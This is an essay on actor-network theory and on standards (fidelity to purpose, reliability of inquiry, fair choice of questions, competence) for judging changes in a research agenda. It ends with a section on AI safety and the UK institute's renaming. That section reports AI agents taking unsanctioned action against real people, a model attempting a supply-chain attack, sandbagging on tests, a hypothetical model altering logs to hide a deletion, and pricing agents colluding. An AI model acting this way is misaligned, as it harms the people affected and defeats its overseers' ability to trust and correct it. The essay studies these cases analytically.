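Whittle and Spicer (2008), in *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?*, chose a narrower target, the use of ANT by people who study organisations. They take three tests of critical research from Valérie Fournier and Chris Grey:

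- Denaturalisation means recognising that present arrangements are neither natural nor inevitable.
- Reflexivity means that researchers acknowledge their own part in producing the knowledge they report.
- An anti-performative stance means looking for new forms of social order, instead of asking only how to reach given ends by means that keep existing power in place.

Whittle and Spicer think ANT fails all three. On denaturalisation, they object that its users explain events by the built-in properties of things. Callon, for example, attributed the failure of a French electric car partly to a catalyst in its fuel cells. Whittle and Spicer would rather ask who gets to decide what a technology is and does. They also complain that organisational researchers write as if nobody could escape a finished network, when almost every change in a workplace meets resistance from someone.

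On reflexivity, they point out that researchers have applied Callon's four steps to academic publishing, management fashions and corporate environmental policy as though the steps were facts that only needed confirming. Few fishermen would talk about scallops as Callon does, yet his account seems to carry more authority than theirs. Actor-network theorists explain how other people's claims came to count as true but seldom do the same for their own, although their field also has journals, courses and grants.

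These two tests have little to do with whether a change was for the worse. A critic often needs to know that the catalyst failed, perhaps to hold the manufacturer responsible. Whittle and Spicer themselves see a tension between doubting all claims about reality and insisting that injustice is real.

Their political argument matters more. They think a neutral description of a network helps keep it in place, and that a theory without levels can't show how unequally people's chances are distributed. *What has become of critique* also raises the concern about inequality, though it credits ANT with analytical precision and close attention to what people actually do. Whittle and Spicer add that ANT does not morally distinguish coercion, corruption and intimidation from persuasion, negotiation and reward.

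In the scallop study, Callon says that a group may win over an ally by force, by seduction or simply by asking. But he calls all of these interessement, and the term gives a reader no reason to prefer asking. If a field changed its agenda after a donor threatened its director, an actor-network theorist would probably find and report the threat, but the reader would have to supply the objection to threats.

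### "To reveal is to critique"

Doolin and Lowe (2002), in *To Reveal is to Critique*, took the opposite side. They thought that critical research on management had plenty of concepts but too little evidence, and that ANT's careful tracing of networks was a good way to gather more. Their argument is more modest than their title, because they offer ANT as an aid to a critical project taken from earlier work, and the standards for judgment come from that project.

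A made-up case can test the stronger claim in the title. Five biologists want to bring salmon back to a river with four dams, and set out to learn whether the dams should come down. The power company won't pay for that research, but it will pay for research on fish ladders, the stepped channels that let fish climb past a dam. Ten years later the group has forty staff and works almost entirely on ladders. It published one paper on removing the dams, in its second year. Twice as many salmon now get past the lowest dam, and none reach the villages above the highest.

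A supporter and an opponent of the change could both accept every sentence of this description. The supporter will say that the group doubled the number of salmon in a river where nobody was ever going to remove a dam, while the opponent will say that the people best able to argue for removal now spend their working lives making the dams acceptable.

More detail would narrow the disagreement. Minutes might show that in the third year the company had nearly agreed to take out the top dam, and the supporter would then have to concede a little. But the minutes couldn't show how much electricity a village's fish are worth. A writer could also imply a verdict by saying that the group "abandoned" the question of removal, but the supporter would object to the word, and the two sides would be no closer to agreeing.

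Revealing a fact can amount to criticism when the audience already has a standard for judging it. If the company had secretly paid the group's leader, a reporter could criticize the payment just by publishing the bank statement, because nearly everyone objects to secret payments. People have not agreed on a similar rule about ladders and dams.

Latour doesn't think a description is automatically critical either. When the student in his dialogue wants a "critical edge", the professor says that a study has one only if it changes what the people in it do, and that most studies will fail to do this. But this is a test of influence, and a study could change what the biologists do and still leave the river in worse condition.

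Later authors have suggested other meanings for critique. In Blok and Farías's *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory*, Fabián Muniesa wants to examine the tensions in how people turn things into capital, while Michael Guggenheim wants researchers to modify a practice experimentally as well as examine it. Guggenheim's proposal is attractive, but researchers who modify a practice still need a way to tell whether the change helped.

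### Latour's due process

In *Politics of Nature*, published in English in 2004, Latour proposed a standard. He wanted to replace the usual division of labour, in which scientists supply the facts and everyone else argues about values, with a procedure for deciding which people, animals, diseases or machines a community will include.

The procedure has four requirements. The community must let new candidates trouble it and not dismiss them because they are inconvenient. It must consult those whom the decision concerns, through spokesmen if they can't speak. It must then rank the candidates openly against what it already accepts. Finally, it must settle the matter and stop arguing for a while. Any exclusion is explicit and provisional, and the excluded can appeal.

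Latour's example is the roughly eight thousand people who died each year on French roads. France had in practice ranked fast driving above their lives. He thinks the country should admit that this was a decision and expect the issue to be raised again.

On this basis, one could ask the salmon biologists whether they consulted the villages above the top dam before they turned to ladders, and whether they decided that removal mattered less or it just went unfunded. One could also ask whether the question could come back, or whether everyone who knew how to study it has left. If nobody asked the villages, nobody decided anything and the last specialist retired in the sixth year, that is a serious charge against the group, and it doesn't depend on any view about dams. This approach also covers people like Star, whom the builders of a network never thought to enrol, because it counts failing to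 consult them as a fault.

But a group can follow the procedure perfectly and still make a bad decision about the river. The biologists might have held meetings in every village, ranked removal last for reasons they published, promised to review the decision in five years, and still been mistaken about how salmon breed. They might also have consulted nobody and chosen the best plan available. The test of due process can show that people made a decision badly, which is a reason to distrust it but doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

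The procedure also needs judgements that it doesn't supply. Latour forbids arbitrary exclusions, but somebody has to decide which ones are arbitrary. Nobody would blame the biologists for failing to consult astrologers, because astrologers know nothing about salmon. But in his rules of method, Latour told analysts not to rely on that sort of claim while people are still arguing about it.

An appeal can undo an exclusion only while there is something left to save. If the salmon that used to breed above the top dam die out in the seventh year, a successful appeal in the tenth won't bring back that stock. The community would have needed to know in advance which exclusions it could undo.

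Whittle and Spicer call the plan to bring nonhumans into politics "a worthy gesture", but worry that it diminishes political action. They cite Hannah Arendt, for whom such action means trying to create new relations between people, which a door closer repeating the same movement doesn't do. This is a fair objection to the word "politics" but a weaker one to the procedure, since the salmon's spokespeople would be ordinary people whom others could question.

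### Mol's competing realities

The Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol examined the question of standards in a hospital, by studying how doctors dealt with atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries, in patients' legs. In the consulting room the disease was pain when a patient walked, and under the pathologist's microscope it was a thickened vessel wall. The two often go together, but some people have badly narrowed arteries and walk without pain.

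Mol claims that the different practices produce somewhat different diseases, which the staff have to work to coordinate into one. This is a stronger claim than the usual one, that the doctors had different views of one disease. Choosing which version should guide treatment is then a matter of what she calls ontological politics, ontology being the study of what exists. For example, a patient may learn to walk further through exercise while the artery stays as narrow as before. Whether the treatment has succeeded depends on whether the disease is pain on walking or a narrow artery.

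This is useful even to someone who doesn't accept that there are several diseases. The salmon biologists could measure the river's recovery by how many fish pass the lowest ladder, how many spawn upstream or how many the villages catch. When they turned to ladders, they probably began to count fish at ladders. The doubled figure would then be a success by a measure they adopted along with the new agenda. Anyone who wants to know whether a change improved a field should check whether the field changed its idea of success at the same time. A researcher trained by Mol would quickly notice such a shift.

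Mol doesn't say which version of the disease is the most appropriate. She wants to help people think about that question and leaves the answer to others. Part of answering it is less political than her phrase suggests. Fish that climb the ladder and die before they spawn add nothing to the next generation, so anyone who wants a lasting population has a good reason to prefer the count upstream. But that reason depends on wanting a lasting population, and an angler who fishes just above the lowest dam could be happy with the count at the ladder.

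### Care

Some actor-network theorists have given up agnosticism for what they call care. In the handbook by Blok and Farías, Daniel López-Gómez describes how this happened to him while studying telecare in Spain. Telecare gives old people who live alone a pendant with an alarm button. A newspaper editorial recommended it in 2002, after 76 people aged 65 or over died alone at home in Madrid the year before.

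López-Gómez began by following the network in the usual way. He found installers who put the equipment in a noisy room because the user refused to have it anywhere else, and call-centre staff who got to know the users personally although their managers discouraged it. He could show how much work went into a device that its promoters presented as a simple technical fix. But he came to feel he was pointing out the conflicts without being affected by them.

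Then he spent afternoons with the users, mostly women of about eighty, who hardly mentioned telecare. They talked about their families, neighbours and routines. Some rolled up the bedroom blind every morning so that the neighbours would know they were all right. Others met or phoned a relative every day, both to get help and to give it. With the pendant, rolling up the blind would lose its purpose and the calls would become rarer, and some of the women felt they were abandoning something. They might end up only receiving care. Many left the pendant in a drawer. Managers and designers saw this as a barrier to overcome in future versions.

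López-Gómez acknowledges that the old arrangements were demanding and that the work fell unevenly by sex and class. Most of the users had accepted the device because they didn't want to be a burden. He recommends that researchers stay with the people they study, notice what those people are attached to and take responsibility for how a study affects them. He says researchers should take sides, but without assuming a general principle that would make it safe to do so.

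An analyst with these habits would probably find losses on the river that the other approaches miss. Perhaps volunteers from the villages used to count salmon by hand each autumn, and stopped when the ladders were installed with automatic counters. Nobody excluded them and the new figures are more accurate, so an analyst who checked for due process or compared measures would give the change little weight. But the volunteers have lost a reason to go down to the river together, and the biologists have lost people who would have noticed a sick fish.

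Care gives less clear guidance when attachments conflict. A mother may value the daily phone call that her daughter finds exhausting. López-Gómez acknowledges that acting out of care can also exclude and dominate. Without a principle for resolving such conflicts, though, a researcher's sympathies are likely to depend on who he has spent time with. López-Gómez spent his afternoons with the mothers, and he might have thought better of the pendant if he had spent them with the daughters.

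## Standards that can be added to judge a changed agenda

A researcher who sides with the mothers or the daughters depending on whom he has visited could use a standard that he didn't pick up on the visits. Sociologists and philosophers, mostly working outside ANT, have proposed several. These include whether a group has kept to its purpose, whether its methods still catch mistakes, whether it studies what people need to know, and whether the people who make its technical decisions are competent to make them. A change can meet one of these standards and fail another.

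### Fidelity to purpose

The US Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, make the Tennessee River navigable, generate electricity and improve farming in one of the country's poorest regions. Its directors promised to work through local institutions instead of running everything from Washington. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency during the Second World War and published a book about it, *TVA and the Grass Roots*, in 1949. Atif Ansar's abstract, in a 2017 blog post of the same name, summarises the book as the story of how political pressures thwarted the agency's ideals.

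Selznick's explanation was co-optation, which he defined as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". In what he called formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a public role and a share of the responsibility but little power. The TVA did this with the farmers' associations that helped run its fertiliser programme. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives influence over policy to outsiders who are already powerful, usually without announcing it. In the Tennessee Valley, these outsiders were the state agricultural colleges, their county advisers, and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers.

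The TVA left its farm programme largely to the colleges, and tenants and black farmers got little from it. The agency also took the colleges' side against other federal bodies, including the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers. The TVA had planned to keep a wide belt of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, but under pressure from the agricultural side it began buying as little land as it could. In return, the farm lobby defended the TVA in Washington, and the electricity programme went ahead.

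By the standard of fidelity, a group corrupts its agenda when it gives up a publicly adopted purpose to keep an ally, and improves it when it finds a better way to serve that purpose. Selznick didn't demand perfect fidelity. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick, 2015), a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, warns against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals, which implies that it may compromise some.

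Political scientists have since generalised the idea. *Trading privileges for support* (Kruck and Zangl, 2019) describes co-optation as a bargain in which those who run an institution grant privileges to others in return for support. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, China helped to fund the International Monetary Fund and gained voting rights there. Both sides adjust in such a bargain. In Tennessee, the agency that did the co-opting changed too, although people who say that a movement "was co-opted" usually mean that a stronger body took it in and changed it. We therefore can't tell who gave up more from knowing who recruited whom.

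Kruck and Zangl assume that each side agrees only if it expects to gain more than it loses. That may be true of the parties to this bargain, but the tenant farmers were not among them, and they bore much of the loss.

The main weakness of fidelity as a standard is that somebody has to decide what the purpose was. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* re-examines the TVA's early history and emphasises conflicts within the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reform programme. The agency's founding board was divided. Harcourt Morgan, one of its three directors, took charge of the farm programme from the start. He had been president of the University of Tennessee, an agricultural college of the kind that supposedly captured the TVA from outside. The agency also declared that it aimed to work through local institutions, and the colleges were the strongest of these in farming. A critic who says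 that the TVA betrayed its purpose has to explain why this aim counts for less than helping tenants.

Critics may also stop examining a changed agenda too soon once they call it "co-opted". Striedinger (2016), in *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective*, studied people who worked for gender equality at four Austrian universities. Feminists had demanded that men and women share family care equally. Many universities instead joined an audit programme that helped staff combine a career with family duties. A critic could see this as a way to get more work out of women. Equality offices also presented training against biased hiring as a way to choose better staff.

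The movement's aim seems to have partly survived when managers adopted its language. Around the same time, changes in the law made equality a principle in its own right and required universities to apply a 50% quota for women on decision-making bodies. Striedinger interviewed the equality officers and found that they worried about being used, but they had also turned some management procedures into projects that criticised how the universities treated women.

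New wording is therefore weak evidence of a new purpose. The officers' actions would be more informative if the two justifications no longer supported the same policy. If a study showed that fairer hiring did not improve the quality of staff, officers who still wanted equality would keep the training and look for another argument for it, while those who had come to care only about quality would drop it.

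### When a purpose may rightly change

In 1938 Roosevelt founded the charity that became known as the March of Dimes, to fight polio. It helped pay for the vaccine that Jonas Salk's team developed, and in 1955 a large trial showed that the vaccine worked. In 1958 the charity turned to birth defects. Few people would call this change of purpose corruption, because the original work was nearly done.

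Most groups don't finish their work so neatly. More often, they discover that a belief behind their purpose was false. The imaginary salmon biologists wanted to study dam removal because they hoped fish would breed upstream of the dams. If they had learned that an old mine had poisoned the gravel there and no eggs would survive, they could have abandoned removal without giving up anything they cared about. To judge a departure from the original purpose, it helps to ask why people held that purpose and whether the new plan serves those reasons better.

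Sometimes the original purpose was bad. A college founded to educate only men goes against its founders' wishes when it admits women, and it is a better college for doing so. Departure from a purpose therefore can't by itself prove corruption, even when the founders stated that purpose clearly and would have strongly opposed the change.

This makes it easy for a group to excuse anything it does as growth. To tell an honest revision from a convenient one, it helps to know whether members gave the new reason before the ally offered money, whether they would keep the new plan if the money stopped, and whether they answered colleagues who objected or waited for them to leave. None of these facts is decisive, because an alliance can also give members a good reason to change their minds. The power company may have let the biologists onto its dams for the first time, and there they may have learned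 that ladders work better than they had supposed.

A group may also not be free to adopt a new purpose, even if it is better than the old one. Somebody who left the biologists money to study dam removal has a fair complaint if they spend it on ladders, however good they are. The biologists could resolve the complaint by returning the money, but that wouldn't help if the new purpose itself were at fault.

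### Reliability of inquiry

A group can stay faithful to its purpose and gradually lose the ability to tell whether it is achieving it. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that this can happen without dishonest researchers, though people who worry about the problem usually look for them. If researchers use different methods and institutions reward merit, industry funding can bias a whole community without corrupting anyone in it.

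A made-up example shows how selection could do this. Of 100 heart researchers, 50 test drugs by checking whether they steady the heartbeat and 50 by counting deaths. A drug company likes the results of the heartbeat method and funds the researchers who already use it, who then each publish twice as many papers as their colleagues. Universities fill the next generation of posts in proportion to the papers published by users of each method, and the company keeps funding the heartbeat group. The number of researchers using the heartbeat method rises to about 67 after one generation, 80 after two and 89 after three, even though nobody has faked a result or changed their mind to please the company.

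Patients who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In a trial funded by the US government, researchers gave two of these drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so judged by heartbeats alone, the drugs had worked. But 63 of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo.

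Under this standard, a new ally improves or corrupts a field depending on whether it makes the field better or worse at finding its own mistakes. This identifies a harm that would be missed if we judged only by fidelity, since all 100 researchers in the example still want to save patients.

Holman and Bruner find that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it is restricted further. This could happen if a public funder gives its grants to the applicants with the most publications. In the example, those are the researchers the company has already made productive, so public money would put them further ahead. Government money helped in the heart trial because it paid for counting deaths.

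Applying the standard, however, requires knowing which methods are reliable, and the field may be arguing about exactly that. Before the trial, many competent cardiologists thought that steadying the heartbeat was a sensible test. A field can also have very reliable methods for studying things that hardly matter.

### Fair choice of questions

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard for what a field should study. He calls science well ordered if its agenda matches the one that ideal deliberators would choose. These deliberators represent the different outlooks in a society. They start with their own preferences and revise them after learning what research might achieve and what the others need. They then take expert advice on the chances of success and try to agree on a fair way to divide the research effort, within moral limits on how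 researchers may work.

Kitcher doesn't expect anyone to hold this discussion. A foundation run by one person could meet his standard if she happened to choose what the deliberators would have chosen. Latour's due process, by contrast, concerns whom a community actually consulted.

On this view, allies corrupt an agenda when they pull it towards their own questions and away from needs that informed and fair-minded people would put first, and they improve it when they bring in needs that the field had overlooked. The standard example is medical research. According to a 1990 estimate, less than a tenth of global spending on health research went to the problems of developing countries, which had over nine tenths of the world's preventable deaths. The researchers may all have been honest and their methods excellent, but it is hard to imagine representatives of the whole world agreeing to that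 division.

It is much harder to know what ideal deliberators would say about a close case. Someone who wants the dams removed will tend to imagine that ideal deliberators would agree. "Undone science" is a more definite thing for an investigator to look for. *Undone Science*, by Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues (2010), uses the term for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored although social movements or civic groups often think it worth doing.

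One of their cases concerns people living beside chemical plants in Louisiana, who wanted to know what they were breathing when the smell was bad. They took short samples with cheap home-made devices built around plastic buckets. Officials could easily discount the results, because the regulatory standards were for average concentrations over much longer periods. Nobody had done the research needed to establish what a few minutes of very dirty air does to a person. The residents' complaint resembles Star's at McDonald's, because a standard designed for typical cases did not cover what happened to them.

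A demand for research isn't always a good reason to do it. Some questions stay open because nobody knows how to answer them, and others already have an answer that somebody dislikes. The tobacco companies also called for more research. To distinguish the Louisiana residents' demand from the tobacco companies', a funder has to judge how much is already known and what the answer would be used for.

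### Competence to judge

That judgement takes expertise, a subject Harry Collins later took up with Robert Evans in "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002). They divided the history of their field into waves. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly took scientists' authority for granted. From the 1970s, they showed how much ordinary social life goes into science, which helped to justify letting more people into technical decisions, but they had no way of saying who should stay out. Collins and Evans wanted a third wave, in which scholars would work out whose knowledge and experience qualify them to take part.

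Collins and Evans describe people with contributory expertise as knowing enough to add to a field. People with interactional expertise know enough to discuss its work intelligently with those who do it, but not to do it themselves. Others have no relevant expertise, whatever their titles. Collins and Evans also discuss the ordinary ability to discriminate between experts, for instance by noticing that one has a stake in the result.

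Collins and Evans's best-known example comes from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In 1986 rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills there. Government scientists expected the contamination of the sheep to fall within weeks, but they relied on studies of clay soils, and in the peaty soil of the hills the caesium stayed available to plants for years. When the scientists penned sheep on small plots for an experiment, the farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the trial. Collins and Evans say these farmers had contributory expertise without certificates, so it is wrong to call them laypeople.

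By this standard, a translation corrupts a field if technical decisions pass to people who don't understand them, perhaps because they control the money. It improves a field if the new allies know something relevant that the old members didn't. Interactional expertise also offers a partial way out of the dilemma that Collins and Yearley posed for Callon. In a later test, Collins and a physicist both answered questions about gravitational waves, and nine specialists compared the answers without knowing who wrote which. Seven couldn't decide which man was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins. An analyst can therefore learn enough to follow a technical argument without practising the science, though it took Collins decades.

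Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans begin their analysis too late. By the time people ask who is expert enough to answer a question, someone has already decided what the question is and that it is a technical one. The farmers, for instance, might have wanted to ask why the government had been so confident. This is a good objection to using competence as the only standard, but competence is still a usable standard for questions like how long caesium stays in peat, where the answer doesn't depend on who asks.

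The four standards can give different verdicts on the same change. Here are some findings that would count for and against the salmon biologists' turn from dam removal to fish ladders:

| Standard | A finding that suggests corruption | A finding that suggests improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity to purpose | They still think removal would bring back more fish, but avoid saying so | They learned that ladders would bring fish back sooner |
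| Reliability of inquiry | They count fish only where the ladders work | The company's money pays for counts on the whole river |
| Fair choice of questions | Nobody studies the river above the top dam, where villages have lost their fish | They begin to study what removal would do to electricity bills |
| Competence to judge | Company managers with no training decide which counts are sound | Villagers who have counted salmon for decades help to plan the surveys |

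All four findings in the last column could be true at the same time as the first finding in the middle column. In that case, the biologists would be doing better and fairer research while hiding their views on the dams. No formula combines these findings into a single grade, so anyone who wants one will have to decide how much weight to give candour relative to the quality and fairness of the research.

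### Compared with what?

Each standard also needs a comparison. Comparing a field with its own past can mislead, because the field would have changed even without its new allies.

Take an invented field of 100 people who all work on its original problem. After it gains allies it has 1,000 people, of whom 150 work on that problem. A critic points out that the share has fallen from 100% to 15%. A defender answers that the number has risen by 50. Both are right, and neither figure measures what the alliance did to work on the original problem. For that, we have to subtract the number of people who would have been working on it without the allies:

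| People on the original problem without the alliance | People on it with the alliance | Effect of the alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 150 | +30 |
| 200 | 150 | −50 |

With the alliance, the field reached 150 people. The alliance added 30 people if the field would otherwise have grown slowly, to 120, but left it 50 people smaller if it would otherwise have doubled to 200. The judgment depends on whether the field would have passed 150 without the alliance, which nobody can observe.

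People can still estimate it from how fast the field was growing before the allies came, or from similar fields that turned such allies down. They can also ask the other 850 what they would have done without the alliance. If most came from unrelated work, the alliance probably drew few people away from the original problem. If many had meant to work on that problem until an ally offered them a better-paid job on something else, 200 becomes more plausible. An actor-network theorist would be good at this part, since it means following particular people through particular offers.

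Headcounts are an incomplete measure. With better equipment, 150 people may get more done than 200 would have without it, and the other 850 may be doing something valuable. A group's share of the membership can also matter because of its later effects. If the members elect the people who run the journals and hire the staff, a minority of 15% may have no posts left in ten years.

The same comparison applies to the TVA. Selznick's list of what the agency gave up shows how far its conduct fell short of its ideals. Finding the cost of the alliance requires knowing what would have happened if the directors had defied the colleges and the Farm Bureau. The tenants might have got their share, or Congress might have cut the agency back and left them with neither help nor electricity.

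### The reply that standards have networks too

An actor-network theorist can answer that none of these standards comes from outside the world it judges. Selznick's idea of a purpose, Kitcher's deliberators and the practice of counting deaths in drug trials all have their own histories, funders, journals and allies. If the analyst traces how the salmon biologists came to favour ladders, she should also trace how people came to favour fidelity. Striedinger reports a similar argument by Elisabeth Prügl, who says it makes no sense to ask whether working with the mainstream co-opts feminism, because no feminist knowledge is "untouched by the workings of power".

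Every standard is the product of a network, but showing where a standard came from doesn't show that it gives wrong answers. Getting thermometers to agree on the Celsius scale took instrument makers, committees and many disputes, yet a nurse can still use a thermometer to find out that a child has a fever. If a standard's origins were enough to discredit it, the same argument would count against ANT, which has its own journals and allies, and so against the claim that every standard is the product of a network.

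A judge can also use a standard that people have influenced. Striedinger shares the doubts about purity but still concludes that equality work at Austrian universities had improved overall. She says she wants research to help transform relations between women and men, so readers who don't share this aim can see where they disagree with her.

The reply does have force when the standard comes from the alliance being judged, as the biologists' count of fish at the lowest ladder may have. Tracing where a standard came from helps to catch such cases, and ANT is well suited to this. An analyst who finds one still needs a different measure, such as the number of young salmon that hatch above the top dam, and a reason to think it matters more.

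## Judging AI safety strategy with actor-network theory

Anyone who asks whether AI safety has improved or strayed from its purpose needs a standard and a comparison, just as anyone judging the salmon biologists did. They also have to describe machines that make and carry out plans, a problem Callon did not face in his study of scallops. Two recent papers use different parts of ANT to think about such machines.

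### Borrowing the vocabulary

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) uses ANT to ask who is responsible when an AI model does something harmful. The large AI companies publish safety frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise safeguards once a model crosses one. Singhal objects that these frameworks treat the model as solely responsible for its failures, even though its judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds.

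Singhal calls this delegation, Latour's term for how a speed bump keeps carrying out an engineer's instruction after the engineer has left. Callon's idea of an obligatory passage point helps explain why people then blame the model. The model becomes such a point because everyone's judgement passes through it, and when something goes wrong, people see only the model.

In a note, Singhal adds that nothing in the argument depends on ANT's "broader ontological commitments". This matters because Singhal concludes that only people and institutions can answer for a failure, each according to what they knew and could have prevented, and generalised symmetry would rule out that distinction. Singhal also takes a standard from outside ANT. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a society's current values determine what is tolerable. By that definition, a company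 that keeps a model within limits it wrote itself has made the model secure but has not shown that the model is safe.

Singhal's point about responsibility is convincing, but the treatment of models that "go rogue" is too quick. Singhal says that going rogue isn't a property of the model, since the same behaviour might break one company's rules and comply with another's. Suppose two models each delete a customer's files against the rules. The first misread an unclear instruction and reported what it had done, while the second altered the log to hide the deletion. People set the rules in both cases, but the developers have different things to fix, and the difference is in the models. Singhal partly concedes this by accepting that training can produce behaviour none of the contributors anticipated.

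### AI agents as actants

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, adopts more of the theory. He wants criminologists to treat AI agents (programs that pursue tasks with little supervision) as actants that matter as much to the analysis as people do, rather than only as tools. He is mostly interested in how agents interact with one another. In one of his examples, pricing programs in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high together without being told to collude.

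Using ANT to examine the whole arrangement is useful here, because an investigator looking for conspirators would find none. But Campedelli can't use ANT to establish that anyone did anything wrong. He distinguishes conduct that departs from what people expect, conduct that breaks a regulation and conduct that is a crime. To apply these labels to the petrol case, he needs to know what drivers expect of petrol stations and what competition law forbids.

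Campedelli also says that an agent's social capacity doesn't imply consciousness or intent. He judges agency by whether a system interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant direction and adapts. A system can do all of this without having purposes in the sense that matters for betrayal.

### Does the objection from purpose weaken?

The argument from purpose relied on the premise that things have no purposes. That premise is less obviously true of a machine that receives a goal, divides it into steps and writes down its reasons. An observer can compare what an AI agent did with what somebody told it to do, which was impossible for the larvae in St Brieuc Bay because nobody gave them instructions.

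Staff at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, had to make this comparison in 2026. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a report on a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, "unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October the institute published a study of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people's systems depend on. To call such actions unsanctioned, the staff had to know what they had permitted, but they didn't have to decide whether Mythos 5 believes or wants anything.

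So an instruction can serve as a baseline for an agent, but a limited one, because betrayal in the ordinary sense also requires knowledge. It is hard to establish whether a model knows about a limit as a person would, but researchers can test part of the question. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes work on sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. A model that can't do a task and a model that hides its ability may get the same score. The institute's researchers try to tell them apart by reading the reasoning a model writes out and by looking for signs of deception in its internal activity.

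An actor-network theorist who strictly used the same vocabulary for people and things would say that both models resisted the test, as the larvae resisted the collectors. This description leaves out what the evaluators want to know. As machines get better at planning, it becomes harder to insist that things have no purposes, but describing everything in the same words also leaves out more that matters.

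None of this means that AI safety, as a field, has a fixed purpose. The agenda that people think has been corrupted or improved belongs to researchers, officials and funders, and an analyst has to work out their purposes from the record of what they said and did.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a good case, because it began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and the government published its reasons both times. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the first remit. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Staff would evaluate models in four areas:

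- Misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons.
- Harm to society, including biased outputs, loss of privacy and systematic discrimination.
- The strength of the safeguards that companies put on their models.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what a system does.

The institute's scope included security from the beginning. It also included growth, because ministers hoped that safer AI would lead more people to adopt it. The institute would not be a regulator, and it would not declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release one.

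It was unclear whether these plans covered bias. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written for the international meeting where the institute was launched, said that other national and international processes were the best way to deal with bias and misinformation. Yet the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave checking training data for bias as an example of what the institute would offer.

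Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services. The Sovereign AI unit, a different part of government, had arranged the agreement.

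Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that models had become much better over eighteen months at tasks relevant to national security, and that the new name was closer to what the public expected of the institute. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to say that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

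An actor-network theorist could describe this as a translation in which each party got something it wanted from the focus on "security". Researchers could go on testing advanced models. The Home Office got help against fraud and AI-made images of child abuse. Ministers could present caution about AI as a way to build the confidence that growth needs. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start", which made the new aim look like the old one. Most of these descriptions of the parties' interests come from the government's own announcements, so they need the same caution as the aims that Callon's three researchers attributed to the fishermen.

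The theorist would also look for parties that the announcements didn't mention. Kyle spoke a few days after a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained of hand-wringing about safety. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British and American bodies still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Finding out whether British ministers chose their new name partly to please Washington would take interviews and private memos, and ANT's methods are well suited to that work.

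The description should go on to what the AI Security Institute did next. Meyer (2025) reported the change for *Fortune* in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a headline that turned out to be wrong about loss of control. The 2025 agenda included research on systems that act "without meaningful human oversight". In a post, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute's own researchers warned that no known technical safeguard would be reliable for AI beyond roughly human level. In February 2026 the institute announced sixty research projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Total funding for the programme reached £27 million.

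Some work on society also survived. The 2025 agenda added a programme on how well the country could cope with job losses, overreliance on AI and failures in essential services. Staff studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people and when they flatter them. But no title in the institute's list of posts mentions bias or discrimination, before or after the renaming. Longer reports may contain such work, but the list suggests that the government gave up a promise more than a large body of research.

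### Three verdicts on the renaming

Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes, such as a pandemic that AI helped to design or a permanent loss of human control, has little reason to regret the renaming so far, because research on both continued and funding for alignment grew. The new name may have protected the institute from ministers who had lost interest in safety, although nobody has shown that it did. The main worry is that work on fraud and other ordinary crime takes up people who could have studied worse dangers. Those dangers also remain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. These are limits of the technology, so they don't count against the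 renaming.

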